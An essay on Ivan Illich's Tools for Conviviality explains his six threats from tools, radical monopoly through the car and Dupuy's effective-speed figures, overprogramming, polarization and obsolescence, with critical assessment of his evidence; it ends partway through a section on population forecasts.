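# Ivan Illich's "multiple balance": radical monopoly, overprogramming and other threats from tools

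## How Illich moved from schools to a general theory of tools, 1970–1973

The "multiple balance" is a scheme for judging when a technology or institution has grown too large. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Ivan Illich (1973) argued that people live in several separate equilibria with their tools, that industrial growth can upset each one, and that a society has to preserve them all. He described six threats. Tools can ruin the physical environment (biological degradation). One type of product can displace what people used to do for themselves (radical monopoly). People can come to need instruction for most of what they know (overprogramming). Power can become concentrated among a few people (polarization). Compulsory replacement can make past experience useless as a guide (obsolescence). A tool can also defeat its own purpose (frustration). His examples were cars, schools and hospitals.

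Illich (1926–2002) was an Austrian Catholic priest who passed up a promising career in Rome to serve poor parishes in New York. In *Ivan Illich and I*, the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos (2026) recalls that Illich then became vice-rector of the Catholic University of Puerto Rico, and resigned in 1960 after the bishop of Ponce tried to forbid Catholics to vote for a candidate who supported birth control. From 1961 to 1976 he lived in Cuernavaca, Mexico, where he was the leading figure of the Center for Intercultural Documentation (CIDOC). The center funded itself largely by teaching Spanish to American missionaries, though Illich opposed most of what they did. In *Ivan Illich as I Knew Him*, the broadcaster David Cayley (2021) writes that Rome interrogated Illich in 1968 and the Vatican banned CIDOC in 1969, after which Illich left Church service and turned to education, medicine and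 law, which he regarded as the Church's direct descendants.

### From schools to services

Illich started with schools. By 1970, he reports on pages xxi–xxii of the first edition, the CIDOC group had reached three conclusions, which he published in *Deschooling Society* (1971). The first was that compulsory schools cannot deliver universal education. The second was that newer ways of mass-producing education would be technically easier and morally worse, because they would condition workers and consumers more effectively than schools do. The third was that a society that wants its members to share learning widely has to limit industrial growth on educational grounds.

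Illich extended his argument from schools to all services by analogy. A school system produces a service, runs as a public utility and defines its own output as a basic necessity. Illich saw the same features in compulsory health insurance and in public transport, which he thought becomes compulsory in practice once traffic moves above a certain speed. The harmful side effects of overproducing goods were already well known. He concluded that overproducing services also has harmful side effects, so any limit to growth must cover both goods and services.

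Illich also had a reason for expecting dependence to spread from one service to the next. People leave school knowing which rung they reached and how "uneducated" they are. Once they let one agency measure their knowledge, he wrote on page 19, they easily let others define how much health or mobility they ought to have. In support, he cited the 17th-century bishop John Amos Comenius, who planned to teach everybody everything in fixed grades and took his vocabulary from alchemy. Illich compared educators to alchemists, who also found a new excuse after every failure. This history hardly establishes that schooling makes people more likely to defer to doctors.

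The philosopher Carl Mitcham (2023), in an essay with the same title as Illich's book *Tools for Conviviality*, points out that the book is general, while Illich's other early monographs are case studies of schools, transport and medicine. Mitcham traces the book's title to the contrast between "manipulative" and "convivial" institutions in Illich's earlier *Deschooling Society*, and finds the book's beginnings in two essays on development in Illich's collection *Celebration of Awareness* (1970).

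### The drafts

In 1971 Illich wrote a working paper in Spanish with Valentina Borremans, whom *La convivencialidad* (Illich, 1978) identifies as co-founder and director of CIDOC. The group was already arguing about conviviality that year. De Sousa Santos remembers a night spent debating it on the CIDOC terrace in September, on Illich's 45th birthday.

The paper was for a meeting at the centre in January 1972. Its hypothesis, as Illich (1974) puts it in the Spanish edition of *Tools for Conviviality*, was that some means of production have technical features that place them beyond political control, and that only a society that accepts a common ceiling on certain technical dimensions has political alternatives. About two dozen people came, many of them socialists from Chile, where Salvador Allende's government was trying to build socialism. To that audience, the hypothesis meant that nationalising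 a factory might change nothing important.

Illich reworked the text for the Zeno Symposium in Cyprus, organised by the philosopher Richard Wollheim, and the Paris review *Esprit* printed that version in March 1972 with criticisms by eleven commentators. He and his friend Greer Taylor used a further version at a law conference in Ottawa in January 1972, the same month as the Cuernavaca meeting and two months before *Esprit* came out. The English acknowledgments nevertheless list Ottawa third, after Cyprus and *Esprit*. *La convivialité*, the French edition (Illich, 1973), gives the same dates, so the list presumably follows the order of writing.

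A meeting in Ottawa, where Canadian jurists and legislators discussed the direction of their country's law over the next ten years, did most to shape the book. Illich traces his use of English common law to it in both the French and the Spanish prefaces. The meeting explains why a book about technology contains so much about rights, torts and precedent. Harper & Row accepted the English text, which Illich called a progress report, in late summer 1972.

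### What counts as a tool, and what makes it convivial

Illich uses "tool" for any rationally designed device (pages 20–21). Drills, brooms and power stations are tools, and so are factories, school curricula, marriage laws and the systems that produce "health" or "decisions". He excludes only things, such as basic food, that a given culture does not treat as open to rational design.

Illich calls a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose themselves (page 22). He adds that one person's use must not prevent another's, that users must not need a certificate, and that the tool's existence must not oblige anyone to use it. He took the word from its Spanish cognate, against the advice of friends. He meant something closer to what Thomas Aquinas called austerity, a virtue that rules out only pleasures that damage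 personal relations, and he warned that he did not mean tipsy jollity.

A sophisticated tool can still be convivial. The telephone is, because anyone with a coin can call whom they like and no official can determine what they say. Illich also allows a convivial society to have some tools that are not convivial, including trains, some schools, some fast intercity transport and even television, so long as everything else does not have to adapt to them. But he holds that certain tools, among them networks of multilane highways, strip mines and compulsory school systems, are destructive whoever owns them (page 26). Here he disagrees with socialists, who saw the owner as the problem. Mitcham reads the whole book as a sustained attack on the idea that technology is neutral.

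The definition doesn't settle which restrictions belong to a tool and which belong to the arrangement around it. Illich calls the dentist's drill convivial and treats the licence requirement that restricts it as an abuse that hardly changes the nature of the tool. But a licensing law is itself a tool in his sense, and he gives no rule for separating the two.

### The two watersheds

Illich explains why useful tools turn harmful through a pattern he calls the two watersheds, and his main example is medicine (pages 1–9). Around 1913, he says, a patient with a disease that medical science recognised began to have a better than even chance of getting a specifically effective treatment from a medical-school graduate. Quinine controlled malaria, aspirin eased rheumatism, and germ-free water cut infant deaths from diarrhoea. People could check these results. Illich attributes only a small part of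 the fall in mortality to doctors, and most of it to sanitation, farming, marketing and changed attitudes to life.

Medicine passed its second watershed, the point after which further growth does more harm than good, around 1955. By then it was causing new diseases, such as infections by drug-resistant microbes and genetic damage from prenatal X-rays. In Illich's account, as the profession's tools became simpler, it insisted more firmly on its monopoly over them and demanded longer training. It shut mothers, aunts and other lay people out of the care of the sick and dying, which created demand faster than hospitals could meet it. New specialties defined more conditions as needing treatment. Spending shifted towards prolonging the lives of the sick. Doctors could still report progress because they measured it against landmarks they had set themselves.

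Illich describes the second watershed in terms of marginal utility. Medicine approaches it as each further step of professionalization adds less to the physical well-being of the largest number of people, and passes it when each further step causes more suffering than it relieves. Medicine as a whole could still do good past that point, since the definition implies only that further professionalization does net harm. Illich often writes as if it implied more, for instance when he calls professional medicine a major threat to health.

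Illich's evidence is uneven. He gives no source for the even chance of 1913, and says on page 6 that his argument does not strictly need either date. A larger difficulty is that, as he concedes on page 7, society has no quantitative standard for adding up illusion, loneliness and prolonged suffering. The 1955 date therefore rests on judgement, while the change he dates to 1913 could in principle be measured. He is also generous to his one example of recovery, China. He argues that China proved a country can suddenly invert a major institution when it trained a million lay "barefoot doctors" in short courses, but his evidence that these doctors reached an acceptable level of competence is a report by a medical college in Shanghai.

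He then extends the pattern to education, the mails, social work, transport and civil engineering, in little more than a page.

### Why one limit is not enough

Illich rejected the use of a single measure of excess, such as pollution, because a remedy for one imbalance can worsen another. Compulsory antipollution devices raise the price of cars and air conditioning. The air improves because fewer people can afford them, but damage to society replaces damage to the environment (page 47). Moving refineries abroad shifts the smell from Americans to Venezuelans. Even if electricity were clean and equally distributed, power tools could displace people's own energy (pages 76–77). Each balance therefore sets a separate condition, and doing well on one does not make up for failing another.

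These conditions are only the outer limits, beyond which no society survives. Illich expected each community to choose narrower limits within them, according to the life it wants (page 78).

Illich overstated the case against technical fixes for pollution. He wrote that antipollution devices can work only if total production falls, but catalytic converters and smokestack filters have since cut smog in American cities while production grew. His argument that the damage gets shifted elsewhere holds up better, since a country can still clean its own air by importing what it used to make.

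### Biological degradation and the quarrel with Ehrlich and Commoner

Biological degradation was the one threat of the six that already worried many people in 1973. Illich's example is Mexico City, where traffic grew for years under a clear sky before smog descended within a couple of years and soon became worse than in Los Angeles. He adds that industry was releasing poisons of unknown potency, some of them irretrievable, and that nobody could predict how they might combine.

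He says little more about the damage itself (pages 48–51), because he wanted to argue about its cause. The usual suspects were overpopulation, affluence and faulty technology, and ecologists of the time multiplied them together:

environmental impact = population × affluence × technology

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, called for population control and stable consumption. Barry Commoner, also a biologist, blamed faulty technology for most of the recent environmental deterioration. When factors are multiplied together, a cut to any one of them lowers the total, so the dispute was over which factor had done the most harm and which was easiest to reduce.

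Illich thought Ehrlich and Commoner were both proposing better management. Ehrlich wanted birth control with industrial efficiency, and Commoner wanted to retool industry without changing the basic structure of tools. Illich treated overpopulation, affluence and faulty technology as symptoms of other imbalances (page 50). He argued that dependence on affluence comes from radical monopoly, and that faulty technology follows when means turn into ends. He blamed overpopulation on a distorted balance of learning, because he thought people would limit their families only if they learned to do so by living responsibly, and that no agency could teach it. This last explanation is weak, since in his own chapter on medicine he says that populations grew because more children survived and more women lived through more pregnancies.

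Illich largely shared Ehrlich's alarm. Mitcham notes that Illich quotes Ehrlich on the charge of being "anti-people and anti-poor" and immediately adopts the quotation as his own. Illich wanted effective contraception everywhere within a decade, and he predicted that feeding the hungry would worsen starvation by 1985, a forecast that failed. But he disputed who should act. If only the physical environment is at risk, survival becomes an engineering problem, and whoever promises to solve it can claim authority over everything that affects it. He foresaw a "bureaucratic Leviathan" that would regulate human reproduction, expectation, production and consumption, keeping people alive but imprisoned in an artificial shell. Its planners would have to believe that a society can translate its values into technical tasks, an idea he quotes from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse and calls erroneous.

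Illich's own remedy is a shared insight that people would be happier working together and caring for each other. This offers little as policy, and he does not explain what happens if the poisons spread faster than the insight. His warning does not depend on the remedy, though. Within a few years, India's sterilisation drive of 1975–77 and China's one-child policy had shown how far a state could go in managing births once it treated population as a technical problem.

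### The six threats

Illich worded his list of threats in terms of rights so that people could see the damage as a kind of injury already recognised in law. He counts six threats on page 47, but five on page 48, five "realms" on page 76 and five "dimensions" on page 84. The one he leaves out is frustration, which sets in at a much lower level of power, before a tool endangers society. A community has to decide for itself how much frustration to accept. Mitcham describes the sixth dimension as the interrelation of the other five. That fits Illich's insistence that the imbalances reinforce one another, but it omits the separate balance between personal cost and return that he defines on page 79.

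| Threat (pages) | Balance upset | Right or capacity threatened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological degradation (48–51) | People and the physical environment | An environment fit for the species that evolved in it | Smog over Mexico City |
| Radical monopoly (51–57) | What people do for themselves and what they obtain ready-made | Convivial work | Undertakers taking over burials from Mexican families |
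| Overprogramming (57–67) | Learning from life and learning from planned instruction | Creative imagination | Accountants who need retraining for each new generation of computers |
| Polarization (67–73) | The few who control large tools and the many who depend on them | Participation in politics | A Guatemalan building site where only the engineer has air conditioning |
| Obsolescence (73–76) | Change and tradition | Recourse to precedent in language, myth, morals and judgment | A car maker ending the supply of spare parts for an old model |
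| Frustration (76–83) | Personal cost and return | Making tools serve one's own ends | Faster commuter vehicles that cost the typical commuter more time |

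## Radical monopoly and the example of the car

Another balance in Illich's scheme is between what people do for themselves and what they obtain ready-made. When a tool upsets that balance, the result is what he called a radical monopoly (pages 51–57). Cleaner engines could in principle cure the smog over Mexico City, but they would not help restore this balance.

An ordinary monopoly is one company's control over a product. In Illich's example, Coca-Cola might get one in Nicaragua by being the only soft-drink maker that advertises with modern means. People there who wanted a soft drink would have only one brand to choose from, but they could still quench their thirst with water or beer. The monopoly would become radical only if thirsty people had no real alternative to Coke. A radical monopoly is the dominance of a type of product rather than a brand. Cars have one where motor traffic makes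 it hard to walk, regardless of whether Fords or Chevrolets sell better.

The definition also requires that the product displace something people could already do. Insulin takes no ability away from anyone, so it falls outside the concept even though some patients would die without it.

### How the monopoly forms

People have a native capacity to heal, console, move about, learn, build houses and bury their dead. Illich says the means of doing so are plentiful as long as they depend mainly on people's own competence. When a major tool provides something "better", people start to give up what they used to do. In *Energy and Equity*, an essay on traffic first published in *Le Monde*, Illich (1973) divides what happens next into two stages. First, people rearrange their society to benefit those who have access to the more powerful product. Then they compel everybody else to consume at least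 a minimum amount of it.

His simplest case is shoes. Many Latin Americans went barefoot or wore sandals from local artisans, and they walked perfectly well. Then, in some countries, schools, employers and public offices began to turn the barefoot away, and teachers and party officials treated bare feet as a sign of indifference to progress. People could still walk barefoot, but it no longer got them a job. Illich insists that this took no conspiracy between the shoe industry and the promoters of development. (Shoes also keep out hookworm, which he doesn't mention.)

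At the end of the process, people can meet the need only by buying. Something once abundant has become scarce, people with less money get less of it, and consumption becomes a new way of ranking them.

### Distance and burial

With cars, the rearrangement is mostly physical. Illich divides traffic into transit, in which people move by their own muscles, and transport, in which motors move them. "Cars create distance," he writes in *Tools for Conviviality*. Highways cut through populated areas and take land where people used to walk and cycle. Once there are ambulances, clinics can move farther away than a parent can carry a sick child, and doctors stop coming to the house. When heavy trucks reach a village in the Andes, part of the local market disappears. Each of these changes makes people more dependent on vehicles. In his view, the harm comes from speed, so clean, publicly owned buses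 would not solve the problem.

French data lend some support to the idea of manufactured distance. In *Automobile versus bicyclette*, the economist Frédéric Héran (2014) reports that people on the urban fringe travel much faster than people in city centres but can reach only a third to a half as many destinations in the same time.

Burial in Mexico shows the same process working through custom and law. A generation before Illich wrote, a family needed only two professionals, a gravedigger and a priest. Relatives organised the wake, the funeral and the dinner, which helped them vent grief and settle quarrels. When funeral homes opened in the major cities, they had trouble finding clients because even city people knew how to bury their dead. During the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket, the church service and embalming. When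 Illich wrote, legislators were starting to make the undertaker's services compulsory, and he predicted that this would complete the monopoly.

The two cases call for different remedies, though Illich treats them as one phenomenon. A legislature can quickly repeal a burial law, but it can't vote to bring shops back within walking distance in a city that has spread out along its highways for fifty years.

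### Why people keep driving

Illich thought people usually discover a radical monopoly too late. By then roads or hospitals are everywhere, and people are out of practice at managing alone and have trouble imagining simple alternatives. *Energy and Equity* describes the "habitual passenger", who can think of no relief except more transport. While he is stuck with a commuter train's timetable, he dreams of owning a car, and once he has one, he envies whoever can drive against the rush-hour traffic.

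Opposition to cars doesn't make people stop driving either. Each driver thinks the pollution from one car is insignificant, and nobody feels deprived of freedom while driving. The problem persists because both judgements are correct for the individual. A person who gives up a car still lives among the same highways. Illich adds that breaking a commercial monopoly hurts the few who profit from it, whereas the public already bears the cost of a radical monopoly and would also have to bear the cost of ending it.

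He expected two popular reforms to make matters worse. The first was consumer protection. Buyers discover that their cars are dangerous, organise, and win safer cars and wider roads. They then trust cars more, society depends on cars more, and anyone who would rather walk is worse off. Illich thought consumer protection might also backfire on the industry. Cars might become too expensive to buy and medicines too expensive to test, and careful shoppers might find they do better by doing things for themselves.

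Illich's other argument concerned socialist planning. He argued that a person in a market economy who treats flu by staying in bed loses only income, but that where the state provides free medicine and sets national goals, refusing treatment starts to look like sabotage. This is the weaker of his two arguments. Britain had provided free medical care since 1948 without punishing people who stayed in bed, and he named no country that did.

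Illich makes a stronger case with a thought experiment about free rapid transport for all, funded by a progressive tax, in which even the president queues for a seat. All passengers are treated equally, but none of them can get anywhere on foot. Fair distribution would leave the monopoly intact, a point that also shaped his dispute with Marxists over ownership.

### Did people simply choose the better product?

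An obvious objection is that people stopped walking to work because driving was better. The transport economist Yves Crozet (2017), in *Économie de la vitesse*, explains the spread of the car in much this way. The car offered fast door-to-door travel at a falling price. A French worker on the minimum wage had to work almost 2,000 hours to buy a small car in the late 1960s and has to work about half that now, and an hour's pay buys twice as much petrol as in 1970. Drivers could also reach many more places in the same travel time.

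Illich's answer depends on how one person's choice affects other people. The first buyer of a car gains an option and takes little from anyone. Once most of the neighbours have bought cars too, employers and shops settle where only drivers can easily reach them. A person who never wanted a car then loses the option of living without one, although nobody chose that outcome. Illich therefore held that people need protection from a radical monopoly even when the majority likes the product.

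I would give this reply more weight for cars than for funerals, and the reason is clear enough from the cases themselves.

Cemetery owners and legislators, not families who hire undertakers, stop people from burying their own dead. Drivers, by contrast, make walking harder for others by driving. Even for cars, the reply shows only that people lost an option. Someone who loses the corner shop may gain a better job thirty kilometres away, and Illich gives that gain little weight.

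*Space-time accessibility supports participation in after-work leisure activities* (2025) estimates who can fit a leisure activity into the time left after work. With an hour for travel, 28.7 per cent of car users could reach at least one, against 13.1 per cent of public-transport users. With two hours, the shares were 59.7 and 49.4 per cent. The gap between the two groups fits Illich's account, though we can't tell from these figures whether cars caused it.

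### Frustration and the 1,600 hours

A tool with a radical monopoly can keep its users even when it wastes their time. This connects radical monopoly to frustration, the threat in which a tool defeats its own purpose (pages 76–83). Illich claims that once any vehicle in a commuter system goes much faster than a bicycle, the typical commuter spends more time on transport, because people lose time in traffic jams, waiting for connections and recovering from accidents, and they work longer to pay for it all.

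He also thought that fast travellers take time from slow ones. In Bombay, the few car owners could visit a provincial capital every week, while their cars held up thousands of bicycles and pedicabs downtown. *Energy and Equity* puts the critical speed at 15 miles an hour but also accepts a transport system with a top speed of 25, which doesn't fit well with his description of the threshold as very narrow.

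The essay's best-known passage is a sum. The typical American man, Illich writes, devotes more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. This includes driving, sitting in traffic, parking, and earning the money for instalments, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. In return he travels 7,500 miles:

7,500 miles ÷ 1,600 hours = 4.7 miles per hour

A person on foot covers three to four miles an hour. Illich adds that Americans spend 28 per cent of their society's time budget on traffic, while people in countries without a transport industry spend 3 to 8 per cent.

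He gives no breakdown of the 1,600 hours, and the figure is hard to reconstruct. Driving 7,500 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour takes 300 hours. Parking, idling and earning the money would have to fill the other 1,300, or 25 hours a week.

### Dupuy's French figures

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, an engineer and friend of Illich who later became a philosopher of science, did the sum in detail. He and a colleague published the results in *Le Monde* in July 1974, and he explained them in an appendix to the 1975 French edition of Illich's essay. Dupuy added up a car's yearly costs, from the driving licence to the parking fines, and divided them by the owner's hourly income to get hours of work. He added the hours of travel and the time that goes on maintenance, breakdowns and hospital stays. Dividing the yearly distance by this total gave a "generalised speed", which English-speaking authors call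 effective speed. His data were for 1967, in kilometres per hour:

| Owner | Bicycle | Citroën 2CV (economy) | Simca 1301 (average) | Citroën DS 21 (luxury) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive, Paris | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Office employee, medium-sized town | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Semi-skilled worker, medium-sized town | 13 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Farm worker, rural district | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

No car had a higher effective speed than the bicycle, and the more powerful cars were generally slower because they cost more. A foreman who drove his Peugeot 404 for 15,500 kilometres a year spent 1,550 hours on it, which works out to 10 kilometres an hour. Illich's figure for the American driver is only 7.5 kilometres an hour. Americans earned more than the French and paid less for petrol, which is another reason to doubt his figure.

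Many readers wrote to *Le Monde* that the calculation must be wrong, because their cars saved them time every day. Dupuy thought they were right in the short run, because people can't normally swap an hour at work for an hour on a bicycle, and they have to live in existing cities. He also questioned his own assumption that an hour of work and an hour of travel are equal burdens. Work gives people a place in society, which commuting does not, and a high income carries prestige even if much of it is spent on the car.

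Dupuy concluded that the car makes the time spent on travel tolerable by moving most of it into the working day, where it looks normal. Suppose a car takes four hours a day, three and a half of them spent working to pay for it and half an hour on the road. A cyclist covering the same distance might need three hours of riding and half an hour of work. The cyclist spends less time in total, yet nobody would put up with three hours of cycling a day, and people would demand homes closer to their jobs. Dupuy attributed sprawling cities to land markets and the size and location of workplaces rather than to cars, but argued that cars remove the limits on these forces.

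Economists cannot easily dismiss the method altogether. Héran's *About the effective speed of transport modes* points out that transport planners routinely convert travel time into money at the traveller's hourly wage. Dupuy used the same wage to convert money into time, so an objection to one conversion applies to the other.

### What later research shows

Héran reduces effective speed to three quantities, the average speed *s*, the cost per kilometre *k* and the hourly wage *w*:

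effective speed = 1 ÷ (1/*s* + *k*/*w*)

If cost and wage stay the same, a higher speed always raises the effective speed, but by less and less as it approaches a ceiling of *w*/*k*. Faster driving therefore saves the driver time, and Illich's threshold does not follow from the calculation that made it famous. However, the formula leaves out the time that other people lose because of drivers, which was half of his argument.

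Changes in wages and driving costs have also weakened Illich's case. Between 1967 and 2012, by Héran's rough estimate, French hourly wages rose by 150 per cent in real terms, while the cost of a kilometre by car rose by 30 per cent. The car's effective speed rose from 14.4 to 22.6 kilometres an hour, and the bicycle's from 12.2 to 13. On these figures, the average car was already slightly faster than the bicycle in 1967. Dupuy's team had taken its costs from a motoring magazine that assumed new cars, and Héran calculates that this overstated the cost of driving by about 50 per cent.

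The bicycle still matches the car's effective speed on some trips. Crozet calculates that a driver on the minimum wage who crosses Paris at 20 kilometres an hour has an effective speed of 13.3, about the same as a cyclist. Between cities, at 50 kilometres an hour with two people in the car, the effective speed is 30. Concorde is his strongest example in Illich's favour. A return flight from Paris to New York cost about 12,000 euros in 2001, or 2,000 hours' work at the minimum wage, which gives an effective speed of 6 kilometres an hour.

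Research on travel-time budgets bears more directly on the claim that speed makes people spend longer travelling. In 1973 the transport researcher Yacov Zahavi argued that people travel for about an hour a day on average, however fast their vehicles are. Crozet reports that the distance an American covers in a day grew from 4 kilometres in 1880 to nearly 80, and that people have used almost all the gains in speed to travel farther. Recent figures are a little above Zahavi's hour, at 73 minutes a day in the Swiss travel survey that *Modelling human activities in a system of cities* (2026) uses as a check, and a median of 82 minutes in the study of after-work leisure.

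If Illich was counting waking hours, 73 minutes is just under 8 per cent of them, which is within his range for countries that have no transport industry. Nearly all of the gap between 8 and 28 per cent must therefore come from the hours people work to pay for transport, which is the most disputable part of his calculation. But a constant travel time also weakens the argument that roads save time. The urban planner Emmanuel Munch (2024), in *On ne peut plus valoriser les transports en s'appuyant sur des théories*, calls the time savings from new motorways a conjuring trick that observation contradicts.

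The idea of radical monopoly has survived these tests better than Illich's calculation of the car's speed. Héran, who rejects the claim about speed, accepts that cars drive out other ways of getting around. A car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 150 times the kinetic energy of a cyclist at 15, so cyclists leave the road. The process can also be reversed, and people have recovered a lost ability more easily than Illich expected. In Berlin, which introduced 30-kilometre-an-hour limits across whole districts, the bicycle's share of trips rose from 2 per cent in 1974 to 13 per cent in 2008.

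Illich had planned to follow the essay with studies of mail and freight, but dropped them to write *Medical Nemesis* (1975). In that book he generalised frustration into "counterproductivity", the tendency of an institution to produce the opposite of its stated aim, as when medicine makes people ill or transport immobilises them. He traced counterproductivity to people's loss of the ability to act for themselves. This made radical monopoly a cause of frustration, whereas *Tools for Conviviality* had listed the two as separate threats.

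## Overprogramming and how tools escape control

Illich argued that people rarely notice how much they lose to a radical monopoly because of a decline in what he called the balance of learning, and that those who do notice rarely change anything because power is concentrated. Overprogramming (pages 57–67) is his name for a badly upset balance of learning, in which people must be taught most of what they know in order to live with their tools.

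### Two kinds of knowledge

The balance of learning is a ratio:

balance of learning = knowledge from living and acting ÷ knowledge from planned instruction

Children learn to speak without a course, by living among people who speak, but most pupils learn mathematics because somebody planned to teach it to them. Illich groups walking and nursing a child with speech, and ballet and painting with mathematics. Some cases fall in between, as when Muslims pick up some Arabic through prayer, although nobody designed prayer to teach it.

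Illich calls the effect of a manufactured environment on people "trivialization". The word probably comes from the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, whom he thanks as a main influence on the book. Von Foerster called a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output, and he complained that schools try to make pupils predictable in the same way.

Illich thought a society learns most when people find out more on their own and also have access to more taught skills, some of which take a long apprenticeship. In his view, specialists do no harm as long as other people can still understand their work. Someone who could never make a ring can watch a goldsmith and see what he is doing. The harm starts when tools become so specialised that people need training even to be customers.

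The ratio doesn't measure harm well. Suppose villagers have 90 units of knowledge from living and 10 from instruction, and a new school teaches them 40 more. The ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, even if they lose none of their earlier knowledge. Illich also proposes no units. His argument depends on the claim that instruction, or the tools that require it, displaces learning that people would otherwise have done for themselves, and the ratio doesn't measure that displacement.

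### Why specialised tools need taught users

In Illich's account, a city child deals with thousands of systems but knows each only from the outside. The child can use the television and the telephone but can't see how they work, and so learns from experience only which button to press. People grow less sure of themselves and start to want lessons in cooking, courtesy and sex.

The telephone is an awkward example, because Illich also praises it as a convivial tool. If both descriptions are right, a tool can hide its workings and still leave people free. Their freedom would then depend on whether they need somebody's permission or training to use the tool, and the telephone requires very little of either.

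His other examples fit better. Ford sold cars that only trained mechanics could repair. Agriculture departments promoted high-yield crops that farmers could grow only with help from managers who had completed years of schooling. In each case the maker of the tool creates a need for teaching and schools pay for most of it, so the price of the car or the seed leaves out part of its cost.

Learning has become a commodity, and people can't get enough of it on their own. Illich thought they overlook this scarcity because instruction comes in so many forms. Schools sell it in yearly packages, the media supply it continuously, and manufacturers print it on the box or build it into the shape and colour of the product. Workers such as accountants are retrained each time their machines change.

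Illich claimed, without giving figures, that training costs were rising faster than total output everywhere. Economists who saw education as an investment wanted to make it more efficient, while those who saw it as the finest product of a rich society wanted to expand it. He complained that neither group asked whether people could learn more from better-designed tools and need less teaching.

### Self-built houses

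Housing is the clearest case of displacement. Vast tracts of self-built homes surrounded Latin America's major cities. Illich argued that manufacturers could cheaply make parts for people to assemble themselves. Families would get sounder, cleaner houses and learn about new materials as they built.

Governments instead brought in public utilities designed for standard modern houses. Next to a new school, a paved road and a glass-and-steel police station, a self-built home looked like a shanty. Officials reinforced that impression by refusing a building permit to anyone without a plan signed by an architect. A family that could have built a house in its own time now had to earn wages and pay rent, and it lost the chance to learn by building.

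When Venezuela and Brazil experimented with high-rise blocks, the police first removed people from their slums. The new tenants knew how to raise pigs and grow beans, but that knowledge was useless in a high-rise, and social workers had to teach them not to keep pigs on eleventh-floor balconies or grow beans in the bathtub.

Illich doesn't mention earthquakes or fire, but a badly built house can kill the neighbours, and a signed plan is one way to protect them. His own description also shows that the monopoly was far from complete. The permit rules took away people's legal standing more than their skill, and many went on building without permits.

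### Libraries, and education without schools

Illich considered the alphabet and the printing press almost ideally convivial. Nearly anyone can learn to use them, the materials are cheap, and outsiders find them hard to control. Even the Soviet government could not stop people from passing around forbidden typescripts. A good library was his model for other collections of learning tools, including tapes, pictures and simple laboratories with the instruments that nineteenth-century scientists used to make most of their major discoveries.

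He thought libraries were turning into teaching devices. Reference librarians had placed themselves between readers and the shelves, and computers were now replacing the librarians. The New York Public Library had become so expensive to run that it opened only from ten to six on weekdays and for part of Saturday, hours that suited readers with a grant to stay away from work. (A cut in the city's budget would have had the same effect on opening hours.)

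Teachers told Illich that people don't learn much from free access to books, and pointed to the declining use of libraries. He answered that schools had trained people to demand teaching. He may have been right, but he offers no way to tell whether people had lost the habit of learning alone or had never much wanted to. Comparing library use among people with more and less schooling would have helped. He does remark that high-school graduates buy fewer non-technical books per head as more people finish school, but this could also be because the newer graduates come from homes with less money for books.

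Although Illich was famous as an enemy of schools, he partly defended them here. He thought the traditional school was destructive but also inefficient, and that its old-fashioned rules protected some of the pupil's rights. The CIDOC group had warned that educators working outside it could condition people more effectively. Illich had already seen teachers count independent study on city streets and field projects supervised by the weavers of Teotitlán del Valle, Mexico, as compulsory attendance. Such reforms seem to give students more freedom, but the teacher still decides what counts as learning, now outside the school as well.

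Illich's remedy was for courts and legislatures to separate education from the state, as they had once restrained the claims of priests. Nobody would have to attend school, and people would reserve programmed teaching for limited occasions they chose.

### Polarization

Radical monopoly makes people dependent, and overprogramming hides the dependence from them. People who think of their own growth as accumulating courses and treatments come to prefer what institutions make to what they could do themselves. Yet many people see that the traffic is terrible or that hospitals are failing and still do nothing about it. Illich explained this inaction by polarization (pages 67–73).

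Large tools need few operators, and there are always fewer crane drivers than people pushing wheelbarrows. An ancient ruler could command only as much power as his slaves' muscles supplied, and he needed religion or the whip to do it. Illich estimated that mechanical power exceeded human muscle power by 15 to 1 in China and 300 to 1 in the United States, and a few people at the switches controlled most of it. Those people then claimed further privileges because their time was so valuable. He says the Soviet government justified supersonic aircraft by arguing that they saved its scientists time.

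Poverty changes as well. A subsistence farmer whom the green revolution puts out of business may earn more as a labourer but no longer be able to give his children the food they used to eat. Progressive taxes can narrow the gap in what people consume without changing who controls the machinery.

According to Illich, people who see the injustice usually ask for a larger share. If women and black Americans won equal pay for equal rank, some of them would get senior jobs, and everyone else would have one more reason to think the hierarchy fair. He thought a women's movement could stop industrial growth if it instead demanded equal work, with men and women alike doing the housework and other tasks that industry had failed to take over.

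This underrates what people can do with a larger share. People with money, votes and legal rights are better able to restrain a motorway department than people with none, so equal pay may well be a step towards the control Illich wanted.

### Obsolescence and the law

Illich thought obsolescence (pages 73–76) becomes a threat when the changing product has a radical monopoly, because nobody can then opt out of the change. Changes in fashion did not worry him much. A manufacturer who improves a car has to retool huge machines, and needs a huge market to pay for them. The easiest way to create that market is to make newness a privilege. Owners of last year's model then feel poor, and the police may order older cars off the road because they lack features that have become standard. Each round of changes also requires more retraining, which further upsets the balance of learning.

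Rapid change also weakens the law. In Illich's view, courts work by having ordinary people judge an event by comparing it with similar past events, on the assumption that such events will happen again. When circumstances change too fast, the old cases no longer resemble the new ones. Experts then decide what is acceptable, and educators train people to accept it. For Illich this was especially serious because he was counting on citizens to use legal procedure to resist large institutions.

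Common law has coped with new tools better than this suggests. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a car maker responsible for a defective wheel, although the injured driver had bought the car from a dealer. The court relied on older cases, including one about a mislabelled jar of poison. Courts can therefore apply precedents by analogy to very different products. Illich's claim could still hold where products change before the cases about them reach a court, but he doesn't say how fast they would have to change.

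### The population forecasts

One claim in this chain can be tested against later data. Illich wrote that voluntary population control is "impossible under conditions of radical monopoly and overprogramming", and predicted that an official programme would start with persuasion and end with forced sterilisation.

Illich called contraceptives a model for modern convivial tools because they put science into cheap devices that any careful person could handle. But he thought people would not use them while they depended on professionals for everything else. He called it absurd to teach Brazilian peasants to rely on doctors for injections and teachers for reading, and then ask them to use condoms on their own.

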